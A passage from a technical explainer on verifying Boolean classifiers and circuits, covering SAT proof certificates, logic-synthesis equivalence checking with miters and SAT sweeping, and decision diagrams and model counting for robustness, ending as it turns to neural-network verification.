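Narodytska and colleagues use a related formula to check whether two networks always give the same output. The formula gives both networks the same input and requires their outputs to differ. If the formula is UNSAT, the networks are equivalent. Chip designers check circuits with the same construction, which they call a miter.

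### Why trust an UNSAT answer?

A SAT answer is easy to check by running the classifier on the string that the solver returns. An UNSAT answer comes with no such string, and a fast solver is a complicated program that may contain errors. Yang and colleagues found an error in their own solver while developing certificates for binarized networks. Comparing the answers of several solvers helps less than one might expect, because the solvers may share code. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that Armin Biere received an award for open-source solvers that many competition winners build on.

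A proof certificate removes the need to trust the solver. It lists the learned clauses in order, and a separate program checks each one. To check a clause, the program assumes all its literals are false and runs unit propagation. If this produces a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones and the program accepts it. The certificate ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

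The certificate for 111 needs only two steps: ¬a, then the empty clause. In the widely used DRAT format, with a as variable 1, it looks like this, where 0 marks the end of a line:

```
-1 0
0
```

A DRAT checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. The LRAT format numbers each step and lists the clauses that lead to the conflict, in the order in which the checker should use them:

```
17 -1 0 13 10 11 3 4 9 16 0
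18 0 17 13 11 14 15 5 9 0
```

The first line adds ¬a as clause 17. Its list of clauses retraces the hand calculation for a = 1, from y = 0 in clause 13 to the conflict in clause 16. The second line's list does the same for a = 0. An LRAT checker only follows these lists, so it can be much simpler and faster.

Solvers sometimes add a clause that does not follow from the formula but leaves at least one solution if the formula had any. For example, swapping a and b leaves the query for 110 unchanged, so a solver may add ¬a ∨ b. This clause removes the solution 100 but keeps 010, which is the same solution with a and b swapped. The DRAT proof format has a rule that covers many such steps, and some newer formats have more general rules.

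The checker could have errors too, so researchers have formally verified several checkers, proving mathematically that each accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The SAT Competition offers entrants verified tools such as cake_lpr and GRAT, and requires every solver in the main track to write a proof for its UNSAT answers (*Output Format*, 2026). According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), a formula counted as unsolved if the checker exceeded its limit of 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's limit. The paper reports that checking usually takes about as long as solving, but that LRAT checking is much faster.

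With certificates, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the solver. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* includes separate categories for solvers that AI systems generated or tuned, and applies the same rules to all solvers.

A certificate does not show that the formula encodes the right circuit or budget. If a faulty encoder adds two contradictory clauses, every query returns UNSAT with a valid certificate. A simple check is to remove the constraint that requires a different class and confirm that the formula becomes satisfiable, since the original input should then be a solution. Comparing the solver's answers with exhaustive evaluation on small circuits catches other mistakes.

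### What current solvers can handle

The yearly SAT Competition shows how far solvers have come on difficult formulas from many fields. In 2025, the best solver running on a single core solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, as Codel and colleagues report. The results for 2026 appear in SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group whose own solver, Mallob, won the parallel track:

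| Track in 2026 | Time limit per formula | Solved by the best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The totals for the two years are not comparable because the organizers choose new formulas each time. In 2026, using 25 times as many cores solved one more formula in a fifth of the time allowed.

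The fastest parallel results come with less assurance, because the parallel track requires evidence only for SAT answers. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, also entered a version that checks its proof while solving. SAtRes reports that this version performed significantly worse but gives extremely high confidence in its answers. Checking during the search leaves no certificate for others to inspect later, so Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, in a paper at the same SAT 2026 conference, split the proof into many files that a solver can write and a checker can read in parallel. They tested this on up to 3,072 cores.

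A 300-gate classifier produces at most 1,200 clauses, which is small by these standards, but small formulas can still be hard. A CDCL solver derives its learned clauses by resolution, so it cannot prove UNSAT quickly if every resolution proof is long. This can happen in formulas with many interlocking XORs, which may explain why Chen and colleagues' solver had trouble with dense chains of XOR gates.

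Two papers at SAT 2026 address this weakness by recovering structure that is easy to see in a circuit but hard to spot in a list of clauses. Beame and Sun built an experimental solver, Xorcle, that learns clauses made of whole XOR equations. It beat the established solvers Kissat and CryptoMiniSat on a selection of formulas written with such equations. Pollitt and colleagues instead look for XOR patterns in ordinary learned clauses and give each pattern a new variable, which substantially improved results on several hard families of formulas.

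## How do logic-synthesis tools check circuits?

Chip-design tools check their own work because a design goes through many automatic rewrites. For these checks, they use the circuit's structure before turning the circuit into clauses. A designer describes the intended behaviour in a hardware language, and a logic-synthesis program turns the description into gates, simplifies them and maps them to cells that a factory can make. The changes can be large. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) states that 30% to 50% of the gates first generated from industrial designs are redundant.

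A mistake in any rewrite could end up in the finished chip, so engineers have to prove that the final circuit still computes the original function. They call this combinational equivalence checking, where "combinational" means that the circuits have no memory. ABC, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a widely used open tool for it. ABC uses the same representation of a circuit for rewriting and for checking (Berkeley Logic Synthesis and Verification Group, *Going Places with ABC*).

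### The miter and the and-inverter graph

ABC first joins the two circuits into a miter. An XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs and an OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits' outputs differ.

The two versions of the three-bit majority vote make a small example:

- First circuit: (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))
- Second circuit: (a AND b) OR ((a AND c) OR (b AND c))

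ABC then rewrites the miter as an and-inverter graph (AIG), which contains only two-input AND gates and inverters. An OR becomes an AND with its inputs and output inverted, because a OR b equals NOT (NOT a AND NOT b). An XOR takes three ANDs. Inverters are only marks on the wires, so an AIG's size is its number of ANDs. The first circuit has four ANDs, the second has five and the XOR that compares them has three, for a total of 12.

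Identical parts are easy to find when a circuit has only one type of gate. Whenever ABC adds an AND, it uses structural hashing: it looks in a table for an existing AND with the same two inputs and reuses it if there is one. ABC also simplifies ANDs with a constant input. In the example, both circuits contain a AND b, so hashing merges the two copies and leaves 11 ANDs.

Hashing misses parts that compute the same function in different ways. The first circuit contains c AND (a OR b), while the second contains (a AND c) OR (b AND c). These expressions are equal for all values of a, b and c, but hashing doesn't match them because their gates have different inputs.

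### Finding equal signals with SAT sweeping

SAT sweeping finds such pairs in two stages. First, the program simulates the miter on random inputs and groups the signals that had the same value every time. Signals that were opposite every time can share a group too, since an inverter makes them equal. Then a SAT solver checks whether the signals in a group are equal for all inputs.

Suppose the random inputs happen to cover every combination except 011. The signals then have these values:

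| Signal | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a OR b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c AND (a OR b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a AND c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b AND c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a AND c) OR (b AND c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of first circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
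| Output of second circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three signals have the values 0000101 and form a group. The program works from the inputs towards the outputs, so it first compares c AND (a OR b) with a AND c. The solver returns SAT with the input 011, where the first signal is 1 and the second is 0. The program simulates this input as well, which removes a AND c from the group. It then compares the remaining two signals, and the solver returns UNSAT. This proves them equal, so the program merges them.

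After that merge, each circuit's output is an OR of the same two signals, so hashing merges the outputs too. The miter's XOR then receives the same signal on both inputs and is therefore always 0. This proves the circuits equivalent without running the solver on the whole miter.

The same method works on larger miters. Each proof is about two signals whose inputs may already have been merged, so it can be much easier than a proof about the final outputs. If the sweep doesn't decide the output, the solver tests it on the smaller miter.

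### ABC's combined method

*Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes how ABC combines sweeping with two other steps. Because some miters that look difficult are easy, ABC first runs a SAT solver on the miter's output, stopping after about 1,000 conflicts. It then rewrites pieces of the graph that have up to four inputs, replacing each with an equivalent piece if that doesn't increase the number of ANDs. Finally, it sweeps. If these steps don't determine whether the circuits are equivalent, ABC repeats them with higher limits.

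Rewriting saves many solver calls. For example, it can merge (a AND b) AND c with a AND (b AND c) directly, whereas sweeping needs a SAT call. But rewriting only works on small neighbourhoods of the circuit, so it soon stops finding improvements unless sweeping finds equal signals further apart.

Mishchenko and colleagues tested ABC on 18 miters, with 33,543 to 223,480 ANDs, that compared public benchmark circuits with optimized versions. ABC proved each pair equivalent in 11 to 93 seconds on a laptop, while a SAT solver given the whole miter could not solve 14 of them within half an hour. On 16 industrial miters, ABC took at most 108 seconds each, and the plain solver failed on ten. But the plain solver was sometimes much faster, solving one industrial miter in 0.7 seconds when ABC took 54.

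Sweeping took 58% of the total time on the public benchmarks. One way to reduce this time is to avoid satisfiable SAT calls, which only show that two signals differ. When such a call returns an input, ABC also simulates the inputs that differ from it in one bit. If one of these separates more signals, ABC tries its neighbours too. On four circuits, these "distance-1" patterns reduced the number of satisfiable calls to an average of 55% of the original, and the solving time to 65%. All four were single circuits, because most calls in miters prove signals equal, which leaves few satisfiable calls to avoid. Mishchenko and colleagues do not know why the patterns help, but they suspect that signals that look alike in random simulation often differ on inputs close to one another.

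They also warn that equivalence checking is not a "solved problem". It is co-NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every pair of circuits could also quickly decide whether any formula is unsatisfiable, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. Tools like ABC are fast when the two circuits share many internal signals, which is usually the case when one is a rewritten version of the other. Mishchenko and colleagues leave pairs of circuits with few or no shared signals to future work.

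### Arithmetic circuits

Multipliers and long chains of additions remain difficult even when there are many equal signals, because proving a single pair equal can take a SAT solver hours. Chen and colleagues, whose timings of exhaustive simulation appeared earlier, built a checker called HybridCEC that chooses between the two methods for each pair. It finds the connected blocks of XOR gates behind the pair and computes

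score = log₂(sum of 2ᵇ over all blocks) / N,

where b is the number of XOR gates in a block and N is the number of inputs. The sum is a rough estimate of the solver's work, while exhaustive simulation takes about 2ᴺ steps. If the score exceeds 0.15, a value chosen by experiment, HybridCEC simulates every input. For example, a pair with 32 inputs and one block of eight XOR gates scores 0.25 and goes to simulation. With 96 inputs, the same block scores 0.08 and the pair goes to the SAT solver.

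They compared several methods on 50 industrial miters with a limit of one hour each:

| Method | Miters solved |
|---|---|
| ABC's current checker | 25 |
| SAT solver on the whole miter | 26 |
| Sweeping with exhaustive simulation only | 18 |
| Sweeping with a recent SAT solver only | 27 |
| HybridCEC | 45 |
| HybridCEC's parallel version, 64 threads | 47 |

Most of the gain comes from combining the two methods. With its SAT solver replaced by the older MiniSat, which ABC uses, HybridCEC solved only one fewer miter.

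A miter of two 300-gate classifiers has about 600 gates, or up to about 1,800 ANDs if every gate is an XOR, so the results for smaller miters matter more for small classifiers. ABC solved all ten miters with fewer than 800 gates in 14 seconds or less, even though they are the kind of arithmetic circuit that suits it least. However, size doesn't reliably predict solving time. One miter with 1,319 gates took ABC 26 minutes and HybridCEC a third of a second.

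Another approach is to sweep before breaking numbers into bits. *SMT-Sweep* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats an operation such as the addition of two 32-bit numbers as a single node. It simulates and merges these nodes using a solver that handles arithmetic directly. On 11 test cases, it averaged 44 times faster than sweeping in ABC and 69 times faster than running the arithmetic solver on the whole problem. It compared two designs of a 10-bit multiplier in 2 seconds, while ABC took 25 minutes.

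These gains depend on the design computing with whole numbers. A classifier evolved or trained gate by gate has no whole numbers, except perhaps in the part that counts votes for each class.

If two circuits have too little in common to compare directly, a tool can prove each equivalent to a third circuit. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to guess which standard design an optimized multiplier came from, then proves the multiplier equivalent to an already verified template of that design. A wrong guess can slow the proof, but it cannot make a false claim pass, because the proof does not rely on the guess. *RTLREX* (2026) uses a language model to help recover readable designs from gates. When a direct check is inconclusive, it builds an intermediate circuit and proves it equivalent to both of the original circuits.

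### Does the chip compute the trained function?

Equivalence checking applies to classifiers without changes. After a developer trains a circuit, synthesis turns it into a netlist, the list of cells and wires in the chip's design. The developer can then use a miter of the two to show that the netlist gives the same answer as the trained circuit on every input.

Robustness depends only on the function a circuit computes, so if the trained circuit and the optimized netlist are proved equivalent, a robustness proof for either one holds for both. The developer can therefore verify whichever version is easier and doesn't have to repeat every robustness query after each optimization.

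If the model consists of artificial neurons instead of gates, the check needs a precise description of what each neuron computes. *LogicNets* (2020) restricts each neuron to a few input bits, runs the trained neuron on every combination and records the outputs in a truth table. A neuron with six input bits and one output bit needs only 64 entries. For larger neurons, a formula can serve as this description instead. *EquivFusion* (2026) proves that a gate-level netlist for an 8-bit dot product, the sum of products at the core of a neuron, matches a higher-level description.

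ABC pairs the inputs of the two circuits by name, so the result is meaningful only if each name refers to the same feature in both circuits. Even with a valid proof, the device can give wrong answers if it connects an input bit, such as the one for "older than 365 days", to the wrong pin.

The check must also account for ill-formed input. In the account-age code from earlier, an account that has passed 365 days has also passed 180, so a designer might simplify "first bit AND second bit" to "second bit". The two agree on every well-formed string but differ on 0100, so an ordinary miter would output 1 for that string. To accept the simplification, the miter must output 1 only if the circuits disagree and the input is well-formed. Robustness proofs then carry over only for well-formed inputs.

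Random simulation also needs adjusting when only some inputs are valid. In *FRAIG-BMC*, Yu, Che and Zhang (2025) discard random inputs that violate the constraints or, if too few remain, use a SAT solver to find valid ones. For encoded records with ten numerical features of five bits each, only about one random string in 19 million is well-formed, so it is easier to generate random records and encode them.

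### Comparing a classifier with itself

The same tools can process the two-copy query for global robustness, even though its copies read different inputs and the circuits in an equivalence check read the same ones. One way to build the query as a single circuit is to add a "flip" input for each bit. The first copy reads a, b and c. The second reads a XOR f, b XOR g and c XOR h, where the flip inputs f, g and h determine which bits flip. The combined circuit outputs 1 if the copies disagree and at most k flip inputs are 1. If the output is always 0, the classifier is globally robust for a flip budget of k.

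Hardware security researchers already use a similar construction. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) deals with attackers who disturb the gates of a working chip. It replaces each vulnerable gate with a small circuit whose extra inputs control whether a fault occurs, and it limits the number of faults. This kind of construction can check other properties too. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) connects a binarized network to a circuit that outputs 1 when the network's behaviour is unsafe, and uses standard techniques from tools such as ABC and Yosys (another open synthesis program) to produce the SAT formula.

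Sweeping helps much less here than in an equivalence check. A gate in one copy can merge with its counterpart in the other only if the permitted changes never affect it. If only c may change in the first version of the three-bit vote, the gates (a AND b) and (a OR b) are the same in both copies, so two of the four gates merge. If only a may change, none merge, because every gate depends on a.

If any bit may flip and every string is permitted, sweeping cannot merge a gate with its copy unless the gate's output is constant. The walk that ruled out plain global robustness also shows that, for every non-constant gate, some single flip changes the output, so the two copies of the gate sometimes differ. Sweeping can still simplify the classifier before the developer copies it.

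How much sweeping saves between these extremes depends on the wiring. In the logic gate networks that Kresse and colleagues verified, there are three layers of two-input gates with random connections. A gate in the third layer can therefore depend on at most eight input bits. If m of n bits may change, a gate in layer j avoids all of them with a probability of roughly (1 − m/n) raised to the power 2ʲ. For 100 input bits, this gives the following shares of gates that merge:

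| Bits that may change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 60 | 16% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The circuits that count the votes after the third layer benefit less, because a single changed vote can affect much of the count.

Kresse and colleagues' two kinds of query fall at different ends of this table. Their fairness query checks whether changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, can change the class. Only a few named bits differ, so most of the two copies should be identical. Their robustness query lets every numerical feature change, so only gates that depend solely on categorical features are sure to merge. They gave both kinds of query to the SAT solver Kissat as two full copies, without a separate sweeping step. Kissat looks for equivalent gates itself, but Yu and colleagues point out that it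 must first reconstruct the circuit's structure from the clauses, which takes considerable effort.

No one appears to have measured how much sweeping would speed up such queries on classifiers. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who swept pairs of related hardware designs while checking their behaviour over successive time steps. In an equivalence task, their method checked more steps within an hour than either of two existing tools on 14 of 17 designs, and fewer than both on the other three. It also solved more problems about information flow, which, like fairness queries, concern whether certain inputs can influence an output. But they expected those designs to fail the check, so the result shows that the method finds violations faster and is little evidence of how well it proves that none exist.

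## What do decision diagrams and model counting add?

For a robustness query, a SAT solver returns either a proof of robustness or a single adversarial input. Model counting computes how many assignments satisfy a formula, so it can show whether that input is a rare exception or one of billions. One way to count is to build a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents the whole function, often in far less space than its truth table.

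### From a truth table to a diagram

A decision tree for the five-bit majority vote tests the first bit, then the second bit on each branch, and so on. It has 31 decision nodes and ends in 32 leaves, one for each row of the truth table. Two rules shrink it:

- If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node.
- If two nodes test the same bit and their branches lead to the same places, merge them.

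The reduction starts at the bottom, where 16 nodes test the fifth bit, one for each combination of the first four. Five combinations contain at most one 1, so the class is 0 whatever the fifth bit is, and the first rule removes their nodes. It also removes the nodes for the five combinations with at least three 1s, where the class is always 1. The other six combinations contain exactly two 1s, so the class equals the fifth bit, and the second rule merges their nodes into one.

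Applying the rules to the higher levels leaves nine nodes:

| Node | Tests bit | Ones so far | If 0, go to | If 1, go to | Inputs with class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | B | C | 16 of 32 |
| B | 2 | 0 | D | E | 5 of 16 |
| C | 2 | 1 | E | F | 11 of 16 |
| D | 3 | 0 | class 0 | G | 1 of 8 |
| E | 3 | 1 | G | H | 4 of 8 |
| F | 3 | 2 | H | class 1 | 7 of 8 |
| G | 4 | 1 | class 0 | I | 1 of 4 |
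| H | 4 | 2 | I | class 1 | 3 of 4 |
| I | 5 | 2 | class 0 | class 1 | 1 of 2 |

A decision diagram for "at least k of n bits are 1" stays small because it tracks only the number of ones so far, not their positions. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) constructs one with k(n − k + 1) nodes. A majority vote over 101 bits therefore needs 2,601 nodes, although its truth table has more than 10³⁰ rows.

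### Why equivalent circuits get the same diagram

Randal Bryant's *Graph-based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) requires every path through a diagram to test the bits in the same order. For a given order, a diagram that neither rule can shrink further depends only on the function it represents. Each node represents a function of the bits still to be tested. The original function determines which of these functions can occur, and the rules leave exactly one node for each non-constant function.

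A program can build a decision diagram without first building the full tree, by starting with a one-node diagram for each input bit and combining diagrams gate by gate. To compute the AND of two diagrams, it takes the earliest bit that either one tests, computes the AND of their 0-branches and of their 1-branches, and joins the results with a node for that bit. Brace, Rudell and Bryant describe a software package that keeps all nodes in a hash table, so it can reuse an existing node instead of creating a duplicate.

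A BDD package produces the same node for c AND (a OR b) and (a AND c) OR (b AND c), two expressions that structural hashing in an and-inverter graph could not match. The two versions of the three-bit vote likewise produce the same four-node diagram, so comparing their top nodes is enough to check their equivalence. Satisfiability is just as simple to check, because an unsatisfiable formula reduces to the 0 leaf.

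### Counting from the bottom up

The last column of the table shows how many combinations of the remaining bits lead from each node to class 1. Node I has one, because the fifth bit must be 1. Node H has three: one through node I if the fourth bit is 0, and two if the fourth bit is 1, since the fifth bit can then take either value. Continuing upwards to node A gives 16 of the 32 inputs. The program visits each node once, so the time depends on the size of the diagram, not on the number of inputs.

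The same method can count the inputs at risk. Let f be the classifier and fᵢ the same classifier with input bit i flipped. To get the diagram of fᵢ, a program swaps the two branches of every node that tests bit i. An input is one flip from the other class exactly when

V = (f XOR f₁) OR (f XOR f₂) OR … OR (f XOR fₙ)

equals 1. In the five-bit vote, flipping bit 1 changes the class when exactly two of the other four bits are 1. There are six such combinations, and bit 1 can have either value, which gives 12 inputs. The other four bits give 12 each as well, for a total of 60. But each vulnerable input appears three times in that total, because three different flips change its class. The OR counts it only once. The diagram of V has 12 nodes, and counting from the bottom up gives 20 of 32 inputs, the same number as the truth table.

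The count should cover only inputs that can occur. Suppose a classifier for the account records from earlier copies the bit for "older than 365 days". Flipping that bit always changes the class, so all 128 strings are vulnerable. But if both the original and the changed string must be well-formed, only accounts in the two brackets next to the threshold are vulnerable. With three colours, that is 6 of the 15 records.

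Even well-formed records are rarely equally common. If the bits are independent and their probabilities are known, the program can take a weighted average of the two branches at each node. If each bit of the five-bit vote is 1 with 90% probability, the vulnerable share falls from 62.5% to 8.1%. If the bits are correlated, the calculation requires a more detailed model of the data.

### What a count tells a developer

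Counting vulnerable inputs makes it possible to compare two classifiers that both fail a robustness query. For example, a SAT solver would return an adversarial pair for a majority vote over five bits and also for a vote over only the first three of them, but the five-bit vote has 20 vulnerable inputs and the three-bit vote has 24.

Counting the inputs where f XOR g is 1 likewise shows how often two classifiers f and g disagree, while an equivalence check would only report whether they differ. For example, the three-bit and five-bit majority votes disagree on 6 of 32 inputs. A developer can use this count to judge whether the smaller circuit is a close enough replacement.

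Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that trained networks can be expected to have adversarial inputs, so the useful question is how many there are. This is convincing for random faults, but a deliberate attacker needs only one adversarial input, so the count doesn't replace the smallest number of flips that changes the class. In the five-bit vote, 11110 and 11100 each have 16 strings within two flips, six of them in the other class. A string picked at random from the 16 is equally likely to have the other class in both cases, but an attacker needs two flips for 11110 and only one for 11100.

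A diagram can also show what the adversarial inputs have in common. All six around 11110 keep the last bit at 0, so the attack depends only on the first four bits.

### When diagrams grow too large

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the bits. Consider a circuit with 40 input bits in 20 pairs:

(a₁ AND b₁) OR (a₂ AND b₂) OR … OR (a₂₀ AND b₂₀)

The diagram has 40 nodes if it tests the bits of each pair together, but 2,097,150 if it tests all the a bits before any of the b bits, because it must then distinguish every combination of the a bits. The circuit has only 39 gates. Input order doesn't affect the size of the majority vote's diagram, since exchanging the vote's inputs doesn't change the function.

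Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues note, so programs use rules of thumb, such as keeping related bits together. For some functions, every order produces a very large diagram. Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that diagrams for a middle bit of the product of two integers grow exponentially with the length of the integers. Bollig, in *On the OBDD complexity of the most significant bit of integer multiplication*, later proved the same for the top bit.

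Multiplication poses little difficulty for a 300-gate classifier, because a standard multiplier of that size handles two 7-bit numbers and its truth table has only 16,384 rows. A bad variable order is a bigger concern, since it can make the diagram of even a very small circuit enormous.

A SAT solver is usually the better choice for a single yes-or-no question, especially if the circuit reads many bits. It can stop at the first adversarial input and doesn't have to represent the whole function. A BDD is better when a developer needs counts or has many questions about the same classifier, if the diagram fits in memory. Building the diagram takes most of the computation, and later queries can be fast. Below about 40 input bits, exhaustive evaluation also gives exact counts, and it can't run out of memory because of a bad variable order.

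### Counting with a SAT solver

If the diagram is too large, a program can count solutions from the clauses instead. Like a SAT solver, an exact counter branches on variables, but it must add up the solutions from both branches. For the three-bit vote, setting a to 1 leaves b OR c, which has three solutions. Setting a to 0 leaves b AND c, which has one, so four inputs have class 1. If the remaining clauses split into groups that share no variables, the counter can count each group separately and multiply the results.

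Extra variables in the clauses can inflate the model count. Gate variables from the Tseitin encoding do not, because the input determines their values. But the shortened counter for the flip budget keeps only the clauses that raise its own count, which can leave some variables free. The solver would then count the same input several times. Projected counting avoids this by counting only distinct assignments to the input bits.

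Exact counting is generally much harder than finding one solution. Baluta and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for binarized networks, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Approximate counters are faster but allow some error. They add random XOR conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until a SAT solver can list all that are left. The counter then doubles the number listed once for each condition added.

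For example, 12 of the 20 vulnerable inputs of the five-bit vote have different values in bits 1 and 3. A counter that adds this condition finds 12 solutions and doubles that to estimate 24. If it requires the two bits to be equal instead, it finds 8 and estimates 16. Real counters repeat this with many random conditions and take the median. Long XORs are hard for ordinary SAT solvers, so counters work best with solvers that have built-in XOR support.

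Two parameters describe the guarantee:

- The tolerance ε limits the error. The estimate must lie between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε.
- The confidence parameter δ is the largest permitted probability of missing that range, so the estimate is within it with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, an estimate has at least an 80% chance of falling between 11.1 and 36 when the true count is 20.

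Random sampling is simpler and works well when the inputs being counted are common. About 9,000 random strings are enough to estimate a share of 62.5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But if a million random 64-bit strings contain no adversarial input, the true share could still be 3 in a million, or 55 trillion strings. Approximate counting keeps its relative error small even for such rare inputs.

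### Early results on binarized networks

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that translates a binarized network and a property into clauses and passes them to the approximate counter ApproxMC3. They trained 84 networks with up to 51,410 parameters on handwritten digits and census records. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ answered 97.1% of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each.

For robustness, they reduced the digits to 100 black-or-white pixels and counted the misclassified strings around 30 test images:

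| Neurons per hidden layer | Test accuracy | Misclassified, up to 2 flips | Misclassified, exactly 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% | 17 |

The largest network was the most accurate and had the highest share at five flips. But that share is an average over only the 13 images for which NPAQ finished, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

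The tolerance also makes it hard to rank the networks. If two estimates can each be off by a factor of 1.8, one must be more than 3.24 times the other to guarantee that its true count is higher. No two shares in the same column differ by that much. The same problem affects a test of two defences that retrain networks on adversarial inputs. NPAQ estimated that the original network had fewer adversarial inputs than the retrained one in 11 of 16 comparisons, but none of the differences exceeded a factor of two.

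These robustness queries didn't require a model counter, because there are only 75 million ways to flip exactly five of 100 bits. Evaluating the largest network on all the resulting inputs should take less than five minutes on one core, assuming one billion word operations a second and three operations for every 64 weights.

NPAQ was more useful for its fairness queries, which estimated how often changing a sensitive attribute changes the predicted income. The census records had 66 input bits, so trying every input was infeasible. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 for three of these queries changed the estimates by at most about a tenth, but took 16 times as long on average.

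Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, built exact diagrams instead. Their program builds a candidate diagram, then uses a SAT solver to search a chosen region for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. If the solver finds one, the program corrects the diagram and repeats the search. An UNSAT result proves that the diagram matches the network throughout the region, and the program can then count the adversarial inputs exactly. According to Zhang and colleagues, a diagram with N nodes takes N solver calls and about 6N² evaluations of the network, so a diagram with 1,000 nodes would need about six million evaluations.

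BDD4BNN, built by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this trial and error. Each neuron of a binarized network checks whether at least k of its inputs, some of them inverted, are 1, so the tool can construct each neuron's diagram directly. It then combines these diagrams layer by layer, keeping only the patterns that earlier layers can produce, and ends with one diagram per class. For example, the diagrams for one network showed that whenever it misclassified an image close to a given image of a 1, it labeled that image a 2.

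The method scaled poorly when it had to cover every possible input. A network with 36 inputs required three hours and 152.8 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. The method finished on four networks, but they classified only 12% to 29% of the digits correctly, so none was very useful as a classifier.

BDD4BNN did much better on small regions around an image. Zhang and colleagues compared it with NPAQ on 120 queries with budgets of two to four flips. BDD4BNN answered all of them, while NPAQ timed out on five. BDD4BNN's average speedup ranged from 5 to 1,340 times, depending on the network and budget. Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the tolerance when checked against BDD4BNN's exact counts. This is slightly below the promised 80%, but a shortfall of three estimates could easily be chance.

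Comparing BDD4BNN with plain enumeration gives a better idea of when diagrams help. The enumeration times below are estimates based on the same assumptions as before.

| Input bits | Neurons in first layer | Flip budget | Strings in the region | Enumeration | BDD4BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 4.1 million | 3 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 784 | 30 | 4 | 15.7 billion | 8 hours | 7 seconds |
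| 784 | 30 | 6 | 319 trillion | 18 years | 4 minutes |

The number of neurons per layer appears to affect diagram size more than the number of inputs does. A narrow first layer can map a huge number of nearby images to relatively few patterns, which keeps the later diagrams small.

Later work has extended both approaches. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) builds decision diagrams for neurons with real-valued weights. Yang and colleagues developed an approximate model counter for binarized networks that also produces proof certificates.

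## Why are ordinary neural networks harder to verify?

Ordinary neural networks compute with real numbers instead of bits, so even a tiny permitted change to an image leaves far too many inputs to try one by one. A verifier has to check whole regions of inputs at once, which is hard mainly because a network behaves differently in different parts of a region.

### Undecided neurons

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. Most verifiers target networks that then apply relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

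In the usual robustness query, each input value may move up or down by at most ε. The verifier has to prove that the margin, the lead of the original class over every other class, stays positive for all these inputs. A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

At the input (0, 0), the margin is 2.5. Suppose each input may change by up to 1. Both sums then range from −2 to 2, so the sign of neither is decided in advance. But once we assume a sign for each sum, the margin becomes a linear function of the inputs:

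| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Minimizing a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The margin is positive in all four cases, so the network is locally robust at (0, 0) for ε = 1.

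Every undecided neuron doubles the number of cases. Thirty give about a billion combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of these combinations are contradictory and never occur. A neuron whose sum cannot change sign adds no cases. Around the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.4, for example, both sums stay between 0.2 and 1.8, and a single linear program settles the query. Small input changes are therefore usually easier to verify than large ones.

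### Bound first, split later

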